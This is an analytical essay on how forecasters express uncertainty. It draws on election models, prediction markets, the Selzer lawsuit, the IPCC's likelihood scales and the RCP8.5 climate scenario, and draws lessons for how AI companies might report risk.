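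Suppose a forecaster believes a candidate has a 90 percent chance of winning. Since 2016, it has been safer for the forecaster to publish 75 percent. If the candidate loses, the forecaster can point to the 25 percent, and if the candidate wins, nobody complains. This hedging raises the expected penalty on the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, from 0.09 to about 0.11. An honest forecaster would need about 40 such elections, or 160 years of presidential contests, to have a 95 percent chance of a better record than the hedger's.

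A forecaster who believes a candidate has a 90% chance of winning may publish 75% for fear of blame, or 99% to top a league table. If all the rivals publish an honest 90%, the forecaster who publishes 99% comes first nine times in ten, even though their average score is slightly worse (0.098 against 0.090, where lower is better). It would take about 100 elections to expose the exaggeration, so the public won't find out in time for it to matter.

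The same two motives exist in AI. A company employee may prefer a figure that sounds moderate, and a campaigner one that gets noticed.

### Odds and simulated outcomes

After Trump's victory, Silver criticised how forecasters present uncertainty. He wrote that "people associate numbers with precision", so probabilities may not be an intuitive way to express doubt. For the 2018 midterms, FiveThirtyEight switched from percentages to odds and gave Democrats about a 7 in 8 chance of winning the House. Its 2020 page opened with a sentence about who was favoured and showed simulated elections, including some that Trump won, as a scatter of dots and maps. Its final forecast gave Biden an 89 in 100 chance of winning.

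There is a good argument for both changes. Westwood and colleagues cite research showing that people often misunderstand a probability for a single event, and better understand a statement such as "if the election were held 1,000 times, the candidate would win 850". A map on which Trump wins also makes it hard to think that the forecast rules out a Trump win.

There is little evidence that the redesigns worked. Westwood and colleagues doubt that better presentation or education would help much, because they think probabilities are inherently unintuitive. However, their experiment supports printing the expected vote share beside the chance of winning. This removed about three-quarters of the confusion between the two, but people still overestimated the margin.

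Elections since 2016 have not tested the new formats the way that year's election tested the old one. The favourites won in 2018 and 2020, so readers who had treated 89 in 100 as a certainty never discovered their mistake. In 2024 the forecasts were close to even, so either result would have fit them, and people complained that they were useless. Forecasters who give the eventual winner a 29 percent chance risk being called wrong, but an even forecast can also draw criticism.

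For 2026, G. Elliott Morris, who runs FiftyPlusOne and was one of Gelman's co-authors, tied the uncertainty to elections that readers remember. His election-day post, quoted in Political Wire's *The Final Forecasts* (2026), gave Democrats 54 Senate seats if the polls missed as they had in the 2018 and 2022 midterms, and 50, short of a majority, if they missed as in recent presidential years. These scenarios show where the uncertainty comes from, which "79 percent" doesn't, although a journalist can still quote only the 54.

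### Prices that traders can move

By 2026 many news outlets were showing forecasts from prediction markets, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. If a contract costs 76 cents, reporters say the market gives the event a 76 percent chance. The two largest markets are Kalshi and Polymarket.

A trader with enough money can move a prediction market's price. Suppose a candidate's true chance is 50 percent and a supporter buys a million contracts, which pushes the price from 50 cents to 60. At an average price of 55 cents, the supporter pays $550,000 for contracts worth about $500,000. The supporter expects to lose about $50,000, and the campaign gets a day of headlines about its candidate pulling ahead. Other traders can profit by selling until the price falls back, so this tactic should work best in small markets, such as those for single House races, and for short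 periods.

Feeding a market false information may be cheaper than trading to move its prices. FiveThirtyEight did this by accident on election night in 2018, when its live forecast misread partial counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60 percent chance of keeping the House. The price for that outcome on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50 percent, and yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. In August 2026 somebody tried a stunt with fake polls. *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (Allyn, 2026) reports that the stunt may not have been an attempt to rig the markets, but that worries about such attempts were growing.

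The Straits Times' *Prediction markets open new front for US election misinformation* (2026) mentions another worry, that voters will trust the odds too much and allege fraud when the favourite loses. This would repeat the 2016 misreading with worse consequences. Among 50 races in which the favourite trades at 76 cents, about 12 favourites should lose. Upsets alone are therefore not evidence of fraud or manipulation, including those in Brazil, Serbia and Wisconsin that the Wall Street Journal lists in Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Keep Whiffing On Elections* (2026).

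Some journalists use the markets to check the polls. Yglesias (2026), in *Is the blue wave forecast by polling real?*, did this in September and found that traders thought the polls were basically right. He also doubted that the markets add much, and the 2018 episode suggests why. Traders read the same polls and forecasts as everyone else, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. Newsrooms could reduce the risk by calling the figure a price, averaging it over several days and saying how much money was behind it.

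### Trump's lawsuit against Ann Selzer

A forecaster can also be sued for being wrong. Days before the 2024 election, the *Des Moines Register* published a poll by Ann Selzer that had Kamala Harris ahead by 3 points in Iowa. Trump won the state by 13. Trump and two Republican politicians from Iowa sued Selzer, her company, the newspaper and its owner. *Why Trump's lawsuit against Selzer, Des Moines Register failed on every level* (Belin, 2026) describes their claim as consumer fraud. They argued that the poll was too implausible for an honest pollster to publish.

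A 16-point miss is very large, but it can happen without dishonesty. In a poll of about 800 people, sampling error alone gives the lead a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. If total error is twice that, about one poll in 40 should miss by 16 points or more, and pollsters publish hundreds of polls in an election year.

The docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Trump v. Selzer* shows that the plaintiffs dropped their federal case in June 2025. They continued in an Iowa state court, where Judge Scott Beattie dismissed the suit with prejudice on 23 September 2026, so they can't file it again there. Beattie wrote that a poll "is simply an estimate", that a conjecture about the future "is not provably false", and that an inaccurate estimate "is evidence only of error", as quoted in The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Trump v. Selzer et al (Iowa District Court for Polk County,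 2026)* (2026). Trump's team said he would appeal to the Iowa Supreme Court, according to CBS News' *Iowa judge dismisses Trump's lawsuit against pollster Ann Selzer over 2024 poll* (2026).

The ruling is reassuring for anyone who publishes an honest estimate, but a company developing AI shouldn't rely on it much. It comes from one trial court and concerns election polling, which the judge treated as the most protected kind of speech. Statements to investors or customers get less protection. The nonprofits suing the AI companies also make nearly the opposite complaint from Trump's, that the companies' warnings are right and the companies ignored them. And Selzer won only after 21 months of litigation, which is long enough to make other pollsters hesitate to publish an odd result. CBS News' *Judge dismisses Trump's 2024 lawsuit against Des Moines Register over poll results* (2026) quotes Beattie's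 warning that letting the case go on could "discourage others from reporting on and debating public affairs".

### The 2026 midterms

The November 2026 elections revived the argument about σ. Fisher reports that Democrats needed to win the national vote by about 4 points to take half of the House, because of how the districts are drawn, and that one leading model forecast a lead of about 8. With those 4 points to spare, the simple formula above gives Democrats an 84 percent chance if σ is 4 and a 98 percent chance if σ is 2. These match the lowest and highest final forecasts that Morris lists. Forecasters may therefore have disagreed much less about the polls than about whether a polling miss larger than any on record was a serious possibility.

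Democrats won 255 to 260 House seats and the Senate. Morris announced that FiftyPlusOne had the most accurate House forecast, with a Brier score of 0.0003. But for a single event that everyone expected, the score only ranks forecasters by confidence, and someone who had said 100 percent would have beaten them all. Morris also wrongly tells readers that a perfectly calibrated forecaster would score 0. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who always says 70 percent scores 0.21, and a calibrated forecaster can score 0 only by being certain every time.

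Morris's claim that the site beat Kalshi on all 95 days from August has the same weakness. FiftyPlusOne was more optimistic about the Democrats throughout, and they won, so it was bound to score better every day. All 95 comparisons depend on the same two results, one for the House and one for the Senate. Morris acknowledges that small differences in modelling could have put any of the leading forecasters first.

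The hundreds of individual House and Senate races give a better test. The New York Times ran one, and reports of its findings emphasized different results. According to the excerpt in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), markets did no better than forecasts for most of the campaign, but did better near election day, when polls and forecasts had gone stale. Morris (2026), in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster*, emphasized the site's record over the whole campaign, argued that the early months matter most, and invited businesses to buy the site's data. Williams (2026), in *Prediction markets vs. polls*, reported that markets had largely outperformed late polls in naming the winners of several key races. These findings can all be true because they compare different things at different times, but each report would leave its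 readers with a different idea of which method was most accurate.

On election day, before any votes had been counted, Fisher wrote down how to judge the result. This is useful because forecasters who do it can't change their standard later. Democrats had won 235 seats in 2018 and 233 in 2006, and Fisher thought they should be disappointed with fewer. But new district boundaries might cost them about 12 seats, so he recommended judging them on their share of the vote.

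### What repeated elections allow

Election forecasters know roughly how large σ, the spread of polling errors, is because they can compare old polls with old results. The most important thing AI extinction forecasters lack is a similar record of past errors. Without one to limit how much uncertainty they should allow for, two people can agree on everything known about today's AI and still put the risk of extinction at 1 percent and 50 percent.

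Grimmer and colleagues think presidential elections are too rare to test forecasts. Gelman answers in *Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024) that people can check the predicted margins as well as the winners. Suppose a forecaster expects a candidate to win by 3 points, with a standard deviation of 2, and the candidate loses by 5. A miss of four standard deviations should happen about once in 16,000 elections, so this one result is enough to show that the forecaster's standard deviation was too small. Extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because the only result to observe each year is whether humanity survived.

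This method can still work for parts of an extinction estimate. Forecasts of AI capabilities have dates, margins and several years of misses. Forecasters could calculate a σ from those misses and use it in their next forecast, as pollsters do. Their forecasts of when dangerous AI might arrive would then represent uncertainty more accurately, though this wouldn't improve their forecasts of whether people could control it.

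## The IPCC's fixed vocabulary for likelihood

Election forecasters publish percentages, but the AI companies mostly use words such as "low" and "very unlikely" in their reports without defining them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has tried since 2000 to give such words fixed meanings.

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Volunteer scientists spend three or four years on the assessment and reply to every comment from outside reviewers. They also draft a short Summary for Policymakers, which the panel's 195 member governments approve line by line. Skea, Pichs Madruga and colleagues (2026) describe this process in *Background material*, a briefing for an IPCC workshop.

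### Two scales

For its 2001 report, the IPCC tied levels of confidence to probabilities, so that "medium confidence" meant 33 to 67 percent. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history of these efforts, says that the guidance for the 2007 report added likelihood words but let authors decide how to use them. Authors on climate impacts combined confidence with likelihood, while those on physical science mostly used likelihood, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches* (2017). The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) separated confidence from likelihood and set out a likelihood scale with seven terms.

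| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". An author who writes "likely" may mean 70 percent or 95 percent, and an opponent can call the finding "only likely" in either case.

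Confidence has its own scale, from "very low" to "very high". Authors judge how much good evidence they have and how well it agrees, then choose a level. The guidance says not to read these levels as probabilities. A separate scale is useful because a probability can't show how much anyone knows. The guidance also forbids authors to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know.

Axios says people in AI laboratories use "10 percent" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Someone following the IPCC's rules could not do this. They would have to report that the evidence is poor, and often leave out the probability.

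If an IPCC finding has a likelihood but no stated confidence, the implied confidence is high or very high. This convention keeps sentences short, but readers who haven't seen the guidance won't know it.

### One finding taken apart

The IPCC's 2021 report on physical climate science made several statements about the Atlantic overturning circulation, the system of currents that carries warm water north.

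| Statement in the report | Scale | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| It is "very likely" to weaken this century | Likelihood | 90–100% chance |
| "High confidence" that it will decline | Confidence | The evidence for a decline is good |
| "Low confidence" in how much | Confidence | The evidence on the size is poor |
| "Medium confidence" that it won't collapse abruptly before 2100 | Confidence | Fair evidence, no percentage |
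| A collapse would "very likely" cause abrupt shifts in regional weather | Likelihood | 90–100% chance, if it collapses |

The last statement is a conditional probability. The guidance tells authors to judge a cause and its effect separately, because an effect can be nearly certain if its cause occurs, even when the cause is improbable. A newspaper that left out the "if" would turn the statement into a forecast of disaster.

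The statement about collapse is the hardest to interpret. In 2007 the IPCC called a large abrupt change in this circulation "very unlikely" during the century, which meant a chance below 10 percent. By 2021 it had more doubts about whether the models could show a collapse, so it gave a level of confidence instead. This was honest, but readers can't tell from the two reports whether the estimated probability rose. A government planning for the worst would want to know whether "medium confidence" leaves room for a 5 percent chance or a 25 percent one, but the IPCC deliberately doesn't tie its confidence levels to probabilities.

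Even the likelihoods have no single meaning. Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors calculate some with frequentist statistics, which concern how often a method would be right if used repeatedly, and others with Bayesian statistics, which concern how strongly the evidence supports a belief. He concludes that the likelihood terms express only how compatible the evidence is with a finding. Most readers can ignore this, but it matters to anyone who multiplies an IPCC likelihood by a sum of money to get an expected cost.

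### What readers think the words mean

*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) reports an experiment on how people interpret the vocabulary. The researchers paid 223 people from the University of Illinois community, 60 percent of them students, to read 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and estimate the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the words, and a second could click a button to see the IPCC's table of meanings. A third saw the IPCC's range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and a fourth saw a narrower range.

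*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises a later experiment that compared sentences with and without the ranges. The experiment collected almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. The table gives the typical answer from the first experiment and the share of estimates in the later one that fell within the IPCC's range.

| Term | Median in 2009, no numbers in sentence | Median in 2009, with numbers | Within range in later study, no numbers | Within range in later study, with numbers |
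|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 86% | 90% | 19% | 37% |
| Likely | 67% | 70% | 38% | 48% |
| Unlikely | 33% | 24% | 37% | 43% |
| Very unlikely | 33% | 17% | 16% | 32% |

People interpreted the terms as closer to 50 percent than the IPCC defines them. The error was much larger for "very unlikely" than for "very likely", which matters because a company would use a term like "very unlikely" for a catastrophe. Printing the numbers with the terms about doubled the share of correct readings for the two extreme terms. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the share across all four terms rose from 27 to 40 percent.

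Readers' estimates lean towards the middle partly because of the scale itself. If the right answer lies between 90 and 100 percent, almost every wrong answer is too low. But this can't explain why the typical reader in 2009 took "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three. The awkward wording of some sentences probably doesn't explain it either. The researchers had inverted several findings, so that one said it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent, but they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

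Letting people consult a separate table of definitions raised the share whose whole range for a term lay within the IPCC's only from 6 to 14 percent. The IPCC publishes its definitions in roughly this way, in a separate table like this, and so would a company that defined "low" in an appendix.

Putting numbers in the sentence helped, but many people still misread the terms. In the 2009 study, it reduced the share of best estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 percent, and half the people still put at least two terms in the wrong order. Someone who reads "greater than 90%" and answers 80 may be careless, or may be giving their own opinion of climate change instead of the IPCC's. The 2009 study found no consistent link between readers' attitudes and their answers, although a researcher on the multi-country study told reporters that opinions affected how people read the words. If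 opinions about climate change have this effect, opinions about AI companies surely will too.

Budescu also wants the IPCC to change its definitions to reflect ordinary usage. In samples from Australia and Britain, such definitions matched about 40 percent of readers' interpretations, compared with 26 percent for the IPCC's. Some of that gain comes from changing which interpretations count as correct. If "very likely" covered a wider range, more readers would interpret it correctly, but it would tell them less. Printing a narrower range seems a better remedy where the evidence allows one. In the 2009 experiment, readers who saw narrower ranges gave a range 11 percentage points wide for "very likely", compared with 23 for those who saw the official range.

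### The glaciers that would vanish by 2035

Careful vocabulary doesn't help if the finding is wrong. In 2007, the chapter on Asia in the IPCC's report on climate impacts wrongly put the likelihood of Himalayan glaciers "disappearing by the year 2035" as "very high" if warming continued at its current rate. "Very high" is a term from the IPCC's confidence scale, not its likelihood scale. During the review, Japan's government had asked which likelihood level the phrase meant, but it stayed in.

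The claim was physically absurd, since the larger glaciers are hundreds of metres thick and were thinning by about a metre a year at most. The chapter cited a report by the campaign group WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article based on a glaciologist's speculation, and each writer seems to have trusted the previous source. The date may also come partly from a 1996 study that gave the year 2350.

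In November 2009 India's government published a paper that disputed the alarm about the glaciers, and the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". Glaciologists then publicly traced the error. On 20 January 2010 the IPCC expressed regret for "poorly substantiated estimates" in one paragraph of a 938-page volume, and said that its authors had not properly applied the IPCC's standards of evidence.

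By then opponents were calling the affair "Glaciergate" and using it to cast doubt on the whole assessment and to call for Pachauri's resignation. In the United States, opponents of greenhouse gas regulation cited IPCC errors when they asked the Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its finding that these gases endanger the public. The agency refused, and in 2012 a federal appeals court noted that the agency had not relied on the glacier claim. The critics were citing selectively, because one bad paragraph about glaciers gave little reason to doubt the temperature records, which other scientists assessed in another volume. But they were right about the paragraph, and the IPCC's slow, dismissive response made it easier to believe that the assessment contained other errors like it.

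In March 2010 the United Nations and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review the panel's procedures. That August the council judged the assessment process successful overall but criticised the slow response to errors. It also found that the impacts report gave high confidence ratings to some statements with little evidence behind them. The council recommended that authors explain how they reached their ratings and give probabilities only when they had enough evidence. The 2010 guidance addresses these points by requiring a "traceable account", a description in the chapter of the evidence behind each rating.

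In 2011, the IPCC adopted a protocol for correcting errors in its reports. Anybody can report a suspected mistake. The scientists responsible for the report then check it, and the IPCC publishes a correction if one is needed. The protocol covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had at the time. New discoveries and differences of opinion have to wait for the next report. This limit is sensible because opponents could otherwise submit every disagreement as an error.

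The procedure corrects the IPCC's own mistakes, and would have fixed the glacier date, but it does not correct misquotations by others, such as a newspaper changing "ten years" to "by 2030".

### Do the reports understate the danger?

Others think the IPCC usually errs in the opposite direction. In *Climate Change Prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". Scientists value restraint and scepticism, and they expect more criticism for a false alarm than for a late warning. The need for consensus adds to this tendency, because people who disagree about an alarming possibility can often agree only to leave it out.

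In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. Those figures left out possible rapid changes in how ice sheets flow, because the IPCC thought the published research did not provide enough basis to estimate them. The report warned that 59 centimetres was not an upper limit, but many readers would naturally take it for one. Leaving out the ice sheet changes was scientifically cautious, but it could lead someone to build a sea wall too low.

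Herrando-Pérez (2019) argues that the vocabulary's openness about uncertainty makes the IPCC's reports conservative. The Budescu experiments partly support this, since readers take strong statements to be weaker than the authors intended. But readers also overestimate low probabilities, so someone who reads that a collapse of the Atlantic currents is "very unlikely" will probably be more worried than the authors are.

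There are good replies to the "least drama" argument. The mistaken glacier claim was dramatic, yet it passed review. The IPCC's 1990 report projected warming of about 0.3 degrees a decade if emissions went unchecked, and the world has since warmed by about 0.2 degrees a decade, mainly because greenhouse gases increased more slowly than the scenario assumed. It is also easy to collect examples of things that turned out worse than expected and forget those that didn't. A fair test would count the misses on each side of all the IPCC's old "likely" ranges. If each range had a 66 percent chance of being right and misses were equally common on both sides, about one outcome in six would be worse than its range, so only a clearly higher share would show a bias toward understatement.

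I find the argument convincing for ice sheets, where the authors left out a known danger, but much less convincing as a claim about scientists in general.

The IPCC has since changed how it handles such cases. Its 2010 guidance calls for authors to report on the tails of a distribution, the improbable extremes that may do the most damage. In 2021 the main sea-level projections included only processes with at least medium confidence, and ranged up to about one metre by 2100 under very high emissions. The IPCC separately described, with low confidence, how faster ice loss could bring the rise close to two metres. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains that the physical processes behind the higher figure were identified to help planners adapt their decisions. This is better than leaving the danger out, although a campaigner can now quote two metres without the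 "low confidence", as an opponent could quote 59 centimetres without the warning.

### No new vocabulary yet

The IPCC is preparing its seventh set of reports with the same scales. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, noted that the IPCC had not updated the framework since 2010, despite criticism that authors applied it inconsistently and that the differences between its scales were unclear. In February 2026, Skea and colleagues still cited the 2010 note. The IPCC (2025) outline for the next physical science report calls for the first chapter to explain confidence and likelihood in the existing language.

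The February workshop could have led to changes in the scale. *Proposals for Expert Meetings and Workshops for the Seventh Assessment Cycle* (IPCC, 2025) lists among the workshop's aims recommending how systematic reviews, which search and appraise studies by explicit rules, could strengthen assessments of uncertainty. That aim concerns how authors reach a rating, not how they word it. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical science report for 10 August to 2 October, so a new scale would now arrive late. Keeping the old scale also lets readers compare reports. Printing the range beside each term, the easiest of Budescu's proposals to adopt, would not interfere with that comparison.

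### What AI reports could borrow

An AI company could now define each of its risk terms as a probability range, print the range whenever it uses the term, and rate its evidence separately. Readers would learn much more from "very unlikely (under 1 percent), medium confidence" than from "very low", and they could see whether a later change in wording reflects more danger or worse evidence.

Companies shouldn't copy the IPCC's categories, though, because they are too coarse for catastrophes. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers everything from zero to 1 percent, so it would describe both a one-in-a-million and a one-in-a-hundred risk of mass death. The biosecurity experts' estimate of a human-caused epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.5 percent when they assumed more capable AI. On the IPCC's scale, that fivefold increase moves the risk from "exceptionally unlikely" to "very unlikely". AI researchers' median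 of 5 percent for extinction would also be "very unlikely", which sounds reassuring. A scale for AI would need several steps below 1 percent, and every step on the scale would need a number.

Companies should not leave the choice of words to a chatbot either. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine language models sets of simulated predictions and asked them to pick from the IPCC's seven likelihood terms. The models usually gave the same answer to the same question, but they did not reliably choose stronger terms for higher probabilities, and they did worse at describing uncertainty. Most of the models were small, so the result may not hold for the best current ones.

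Other parts of the IPCC's system depend on the IPCC being an outside body. Its authors assess published research, which anyone can check. Much of the best evidence about AI is held by the companies, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. A company that rates its own model "high confidence" is also judging its own work. Traceable accounts, published review comments and a public procedure for handling errors would help, but an outsider would still need access to the evidence to judge whether the rating was fair.

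Government approval is even harder to replace. Officials who have agreed to a summary line by line can't easily dismiss it later as hype. The closest equivalent for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which independent experts write with the support of about 30 countries. Governments don't approve its wording, which gives the experts more freedom to include alarming possibilities but also makes it easier for governments to ignore them.

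An exact copy of the IPCC would also be too slow. If time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would double ten times during the three years it took to write a report, becoming about a thousand times as long. An equivalent body for AI would have to publish short updates at least every few months, using a fixed vocabulary so that readers could see what had changed.

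## The climate scenario RCP8.5

Much of what the IPCC reports about future warming depends on scenarios of how emissions might develop. For about a decade, many people treated one of these scenarios, RCP8.5, as a forecast. When climate modellers replaced it in 2026, President Trump and others presented the change as an admission of error.

### What the scenario described

To project future warming, a climate model needs an assumption about how much greenhouse gas people will emit. Modelling groups around the world run the same few emissions pathways so that they can compare results. In 2007 researchers chose four pathways from the published literature, and in 2011 they described them in full. RCP8.5 is one of them. RCP stands for "representative concentration pathway", and 8.5 is the radiative forcing in 2100, meaning the change that people have caused in the Earth's energy balance, in watts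 per square metre. Some readers mistake it for a number of degrees, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*.

RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the four pathways. In it, carbon dioxide emissions tripled by 2100 and coal use rose fivefold. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate for this pathway of 4.3°C of warming above pre-industrial levels by 2081–2100, with a likely range of 3.2 to 5.4°C.

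RCP8.5 assumed that governments would do nothing to limit emissions. Modellers call such a scenario a baseline and use it to measure what a policy would achieve. Baselines varied because they made different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. Some had emissions about as low as those in RCP4.5, one of the middle pathways, while RCP8.5 was at roughly the 90th percentile of the baselines published at the time.

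That percentile isn't a probability, because researchers don't publish scenarios in proportion to how likely they are. If they did, about one in ten futures without climate policy would have had emissions at least as high as RCP8.5's. If there was also a 50 percent chance that governments would adopt no climate policy all century, and no future with climate policy reached such high emissions, the overall chance of reaching them would have been about 5 percent.

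### How it became "business as usual"

Many papers and reports nevertheless called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests it is the future to expect if nothing changes. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) noted that the label was widespread in both scientific and popular writing. Gavin Schmidt, who directs a NASA climate institute, writes in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) that banks and consultants used such projections as predictions, and that people planning for climate change often assumed one particular pathway was the most likely outcome.

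The label "business as usual" was wrong for RCP8.5 because the scenario was near the top of the range even among futures without climate policy. The label became less accurate as governments adopted such policies, since a future without them was no longer the usual course.

The mistake was understandable, though. When the scenario came out, global emissions had grown by 30 percent over the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50 percent. If emissions had kept growing by 30 percent a decade, they would have risen more than tenfold by 2100. In RCP8.5 they only triple, which takes growth of about 13 percent a decade, so the scenario could have looked moderate to someone extrapolating in 2011.

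Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who write scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. "Baseline" is a technical term for a comparison case, but it sounds like "business as usual". Also, only one of the four pathways had very high emissions, so it was the obvious choice for climate scientists who wanted a no-policy case. People evidently attached a likelihood or preference to the scenarios even though their creators had written that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of them (quoted from an earlier Carbon Brief article in Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*).

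### The scientific dispute

In 2017 Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that RCP8.5 required more coal than the world could recover, and called its fivefold increase in coal use "exceptionally unlikely". In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that people should no longer present the worst case "as the most likely outcome", because clean energy had become cheap and coal use had levelled off. Hausfather told Inside Climate News, in *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*, that presenting it this way made cutting emissions seem harder than it is and could lead to defeatism.

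*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the scenario later that year because its total emissions were within 1 percent of the historical total and best matched the totals expected up to mid-century under current and stated policies. Total emissions are reasonable to compare because they largely determine warming, but they respond slowly when the trend changes. Suppose two pathways start at 40 billion tonnes a year, and one rises by a billion tonnes every year while the other stays flat. After ten years their annual emissions differ by 25 percent, but their ten-year totals differ by only 14 percent. A close match in the total is weak evidence about where emissions are going. Actual annual emissions followed RCP8.5 until the early 2010s and have since been closer to RCP4.5.

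Roger Pielke Jr. of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, has been the scenario's most persistent critic. In *What is a "Worst Case" Climate Scenario?*, Pielke calls RCP8.5 "falsified", arguing that real emissions are already so far below it that they would have to grow even faster than it assumed to catch up. He is right about the emissions pathway, but a different mix of emissions and natural feedbacks could still cause the same warming later.

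The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Schmidt says that researchers need a scenario with very high emissions for several reasons. To describe a world 4°C warmer, the IPCC averaged models at the moment they reached 4°C, and enough models got that warm only under the successor to RCP8.5. Strong warming also makes effects easier to distinguish from natural variation. Finally, some ice sheet models respond too weakly. Even under RCP8.5, they simulated slower melting in Greenland than observers have measured, so a forcing that is too high may give a more realistic result. Pielke replied under the post that extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate scientific uses, but he objects to using one as the reference case for judging policy.

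How often researchers still do that is unclear. Hausfather said that use of the scenario had really shifted after the IPCC's 2021 report. Pielke answered with Google Scholar counts of about 17,000 articles using RCP8.5 from 2018 to 2021 and 16,900 from 2022 to 2025. He was writing around the end of May 2025, so the second period was about seven months shorter and the yearly number had risen. But the counts include papers that use RCP8.5 as a stress test, which nobody objects to, and probably papers that criticise it. To find out, somebody would have to read a random sample and record what each paper calls the scenario.

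### From a think tank's wish list to a presidential order

Politicians took up the argument about RCP8.5 well before 2026. Project 2025, the policy plan that the conservative Heritage Foundation published in 2023, asked the next administration to act on its first day to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios, including those based on RCP8.5".

Trump's executive order *Restoring Gold Standard Science*, of 23 May 2025, lists agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of using science "in a highly misleading manner". It calls RCP8.5 "a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions", such as burning more coal than estimates of recoverable reserves. It adds, "Scientists have warned that presenting RCP 8.5 as a likely outcome is misleading."

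That last sentence is true, and the rest is close to what Ritchie and Dowlatabadi wrote. The passage is selective because it leaves out the legitimate uses and gives no example of an agency presenting RCP8.5 as likely. But some accounts made it sound harsher than it is. The New Republic wrote that the White House had listed the scenario among examples of "falsification of data by leading researchers". That phrase comes from an earlier paragraph about retracted research, and the order doesn't accuse anyone of falsifying RCP8.5.

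The order also requires federal employees to document uncertainties, including how these carry through a model, and to mention the important assumptions when they communicate its results. They must be "transparent about the likelihood of the assumptions and scenarios used". They may rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary" scenarios only where the law requires it or where the scenarios are "otherwise pertinent to the agency's action".

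Most of this is good practice, and a government that had followed it in 2015 would not have called RCP8.5 business as usual. The last rule is riskier, because unlikely outcomes can matter most in a decision. If a flood has a 3 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected loss is $3 billion, enough to justify a $1 billion wall that would prevent it. An official could still consider that flood by deeming it "pertinent", but the order doesn't define "highly unlikely", and it puts a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations.

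Opponents of climate regulation have also cited the scenario as a failed prediction. More than 85 scientists who commented on a 2025 report for the Department of Energy said it did this. The report was written to help justify withdrawing the finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public. FactCheck.org's *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* adds that the Environmental Protection Agency withdrew the finding in February 2026 but said it was no longer relying on the report. The modellers published their new scenarios two months later, so their revision can't have caused the decision.

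### What the 2026 paper changed

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026), published on 7 April 2026, describes the design of seven new scenarios. CMIP, the project that coordinates the world's climate models, commissions new scenarios for each round of modelling. The team wrote that the previous round's highest emissions "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. Many of the old low-emission pathways were also out of date, because emissions hadn't fallen in the 2020s as those pathways assumed.

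The final data came out on 1 September. *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) compares the new scenarios with the previous set by running both through the same simple climate model.

| | Previous set | New set |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in 2100, highest scenario | 4.7°C | 3.3°C |
| Warming in 2100, lowest scenario | 1.5°C | 1.6°C |
| Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100, highest scenario | 7,600 billion tonnes | 3,820 billion tonnes |
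| Carbon dioxide emitted 2024–2100, lowest scenario | 110 billion tonnes | 310 billion tonnes |

The table understates the change at the bottom of the range. Warming in the new lowest scenario peaks at about 1.8°C in mid-century, and its later decline depends on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. No scenario now keeps warming below 1.5°C throughout. Detlef van Vuuren, the lead author, told FactCheck.org that this was "by far the most important news" in the paper. Most headlines left it out, which is selective citation, although the top of the range moved many more degrees than the bottom.

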